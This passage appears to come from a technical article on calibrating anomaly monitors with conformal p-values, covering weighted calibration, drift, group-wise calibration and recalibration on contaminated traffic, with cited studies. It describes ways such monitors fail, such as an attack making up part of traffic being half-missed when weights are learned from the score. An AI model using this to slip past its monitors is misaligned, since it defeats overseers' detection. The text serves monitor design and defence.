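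Breaking ties at random removes the floor, because an input that scores above the whole calibration set then gets a random p-value between zero and the floor. But if the input's own weight is large, that range is wide, and an obvious anomaly can be missed if the random p-value comes out high. On the tumour data, testing with randomized p-values detected 44% of the anomalies without weights and 9% with weights.

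As a remedy, Hennhöfer and Preisach weight the smooth-curve p-values in their Python package, which have no finite-sample guarantee. The weighted version detected 35% of the tumour anomalies, and false discoveries stayed near or below the target in most of the experiments.

The experiments split each dataset at random, and the paper does not describe any added shift. The normal inputs should therefore have had nearly equal weights, and the loss of power came largely from estimating weights unnecessarily. The estimation method may have made this worse. About 5% of the test inputs were anomalies, and a classifier that learns to tell test inputs from calibration inputs will tend to give anomalies the largest weights. Since an input's own weight sets its smallest possible p-value, this raises the minimum p-value for anomalies and makes them harder to detect. Hennhöfer and Preisach limit the problem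 by capping extreme weights.

### Fixed weights for gradual drift

Barber and colleagues use weights that do not require a density ratio. The operator fixes them in advance, usually so that recent calibration inputs count more. The new input has a weight of 1, and the added error is at most

(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution changes if the new input trades places with calibration input i. For independent inputs, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the two inputs' own distributions. Small weights on old inputs therefore keep the bound low if the traffic drifts gradually. If nothing has changed, every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds exactly, which is not true of estimated density ratios. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% target over a long stretch, while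 the weighted ones stayed close to it.

Fixed weights also limit how small the p-value can get. If each input counts 1% less than the one after it, the weights add up to less than 99 however long the history is. The smallest possible p-value is then just above 1%, so the monitor can never raise an alarm at the 1% level.

### A measured failure and repair in particle physics

Physicists searching for new particles face a similar calibration problem. A new particle would appear as extra collisions near one mass, so physicists train an anomaly detector and calibrate it on collisions at neighbouring masses, which should contain only known processes. Araz and Spannowsky (2026) tested this in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* on public simulated data, where they knew which collisions were ordinary.

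The average score of ordinary collisions was 0.283 at the neighbouring masses and 0.292 in the search region. This small difference raised the false-alarm rate from a nominal 5% to 8.7%. The two bounds therefore imply that c was at least 1.74 and d at least 3.7%. When Araz and Spannowsky instead calibrated on ordinary collisions from the search region, the rate was 4.5%, but a real search could not identify those collisions.

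The rate stayed at about 8.7% as the calibration set grew from 100 collisions to 380,000, because a larger set only gives a more precise estimate of the threshold for the wrong distribution. Over the 62,000 collisions in the search region, the excess flags produced an apparent signal of 46 standard deviations, almost none of which was real. An operator who watches the number of flags for signs of an attack could be misled in the same way.

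To correct this, Araz and Spannowsky trained a classifier to tell the two regions apart from the anomaly score alone, and used its output to estimate the weights. The false-alarm rate returned to 5.0%, and the excess shrank to 0.2 standard deviations. Weighting also raised the median p-value of true signals, from 0.049 to 0.087 when they made up 1% of the search region and from 0.048 to 0.105 when they made up 5%. The smallest possible p-value became about 2.4 times as large.

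Learning weights from the score is convenient because the score is one number instead of thousands of activations, but it can make a monitor miss anomalies. If the estimated ratio were perfect, the weighted calibration scores would have the same distribution as the scores of all deployed traffic, including anomalies. A 5% threshold would then flag about 5% of deployed inputs whatever they contained. If an attack made up 10% of traffic and had the highest scores, the monitor would catch only about half of it. Real estimates are smoother than the true ratio, which may be why a stronger planted signal still stood out in a later test, at 7.4 standard deviations. An operator could avoid the problem by basing the weights on harmless properties of the traffic, such as its language or topic.

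### Separate calibration for each group

If the operator can sort inputs into groups, each new input can be compared only with calibration inputs from its own group, and no weights are needed. Statisticians call this Mondrian calibration. The rank argument applies within each group, so the false-alarm rate is at most α in every group, such as code or prose. The overall rate is an average of the group rates, so it is also at most α, however the mix changes. Tripling the share of code, as in the earlier example, would not affect the guarantee.

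Araz and Spannowsky show in a simulation that p-values from a single pooled calibration set can look valid overall but be miscalibrated within groups. The scores of ordinary inputs rose steadily across six groups. The average p-value should have been about 0.5 in each group, but it ranged from 0.66 in the lowest-scoring group to 0.33 in the highest. Calibrating each group separately corrected all six.

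The operator has to define the groups before looking at the scores, and each group needs its own calibration set. For 20 languages at the 1% level, this means 99 inputs per language, or 1,980 in total. For 95% confidence in each language, the total rises to 5,980. Small groups may not have enough inputs for their own calibration set. In Gao's audit, both of the text-based monitor's false alarms at the 5% budget came from tasks in the messaging program Slack. They made up 14.3% of the Slack cases but only 2.7% of all cases, and there were too few Slack cases to calibrate separately.

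Grouping provides no guarantee for a kind of input that has no calibration data. The operator must decide beforehand whether to flag such inputs, pass them or send them to another monitor. Grouping also fails if the inputs within a group change, for example if users start writing a different kind of code.

### Recalibrating on deployed traffic

The most direct repair is to recalibrate on recent normal inputs. Tehabsim and colleagues found that recalibrating on real users' prompts improved control of false alarms. After a model update, the operator can recalibrate by running stored normal inputs through the new model, as long as those inputs still resemble the traffic. Duan repaired damaged probes without labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But realignment changes the function that produces the score, so the operator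 still has to recalibrate the threshold.

Deployed traffic used for calibration may contain unnoticed anomalies, which mostly cause a monitor to flag too few inputs. With 999 calibration inputs and α = 1%, a new input must outscore the tenth-highest calibration score to be flagged. If ten of the calibration inputs are extreme anomalies, the new input must outscore at least one of them, so the monitor flags almost nothing.

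Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured how outliers in the calibration set affect the false-alarm rate on six image datasets, with a target rate of 1%. The rate fell to 0.8% when outliers made up 1% of the calibration set and to 0.4% when they made up 5%. In the second case, the detector would have caught almost twice as many outliers with a clean calibration set.

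Anomalies among the calibration inputs can slightly raise the false-alarm rate if their scores are unusually low. Suppose each calibration input is independently an anomaly with probability ε. Any event is then at most 1/(1 − ε) times as likely among normal inputs as in the contaminated mixture, so the first bound gives a rate of at most α/(1 − ε). With 5% contamination, a 1% target becomes at most about 1.05%. This bound does not cover anomalies in the data used to build the detector, which can make the score worse.

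Deleting the highest scores without checking them is more dangerous. When Bashari and colleagues removed as many top scores as there were outliers, the false-alarm rate rose to 1.7% with 1% contamination and to 3.6% with 5%, because many of the deleted images were normal. They propose instead that people check the 50 highest scores and remove only the confirmed outliers. With 1% and 3% contamination, the false-alarm rate was then 1.0%, and power was almost the same as with a clean set. With 5%, the rate was 0.8%, and the method recovered most of the lost power. Their theorem requires the number of checked inputs to be at most α(n + 1), so 50 checks at the 1% level need at least 4,999 calibration inputs. Using the 50 checks to build a small random calibration set would not work at this level, because a set of 50 cannot produce a p-value below 1/51.

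An automatic system can make the deletion mistake without anyone noticing if it recalibrates every month on the inputs it did not flag the month before. Each recalibration drops the highest-scoring 1% of the remaining normal inputs from the calibration set, which lowers the threshold. After k rounds, a monitor meant to flag 1% of normal inputs flags 1 − 0.99^(k+1) of them, which is 2.0% after one round and 10.5% after ten, even if the traffic never changes. To prevent this, reviewers have to check the flagged inputs and return the normal ones to the calibration set.
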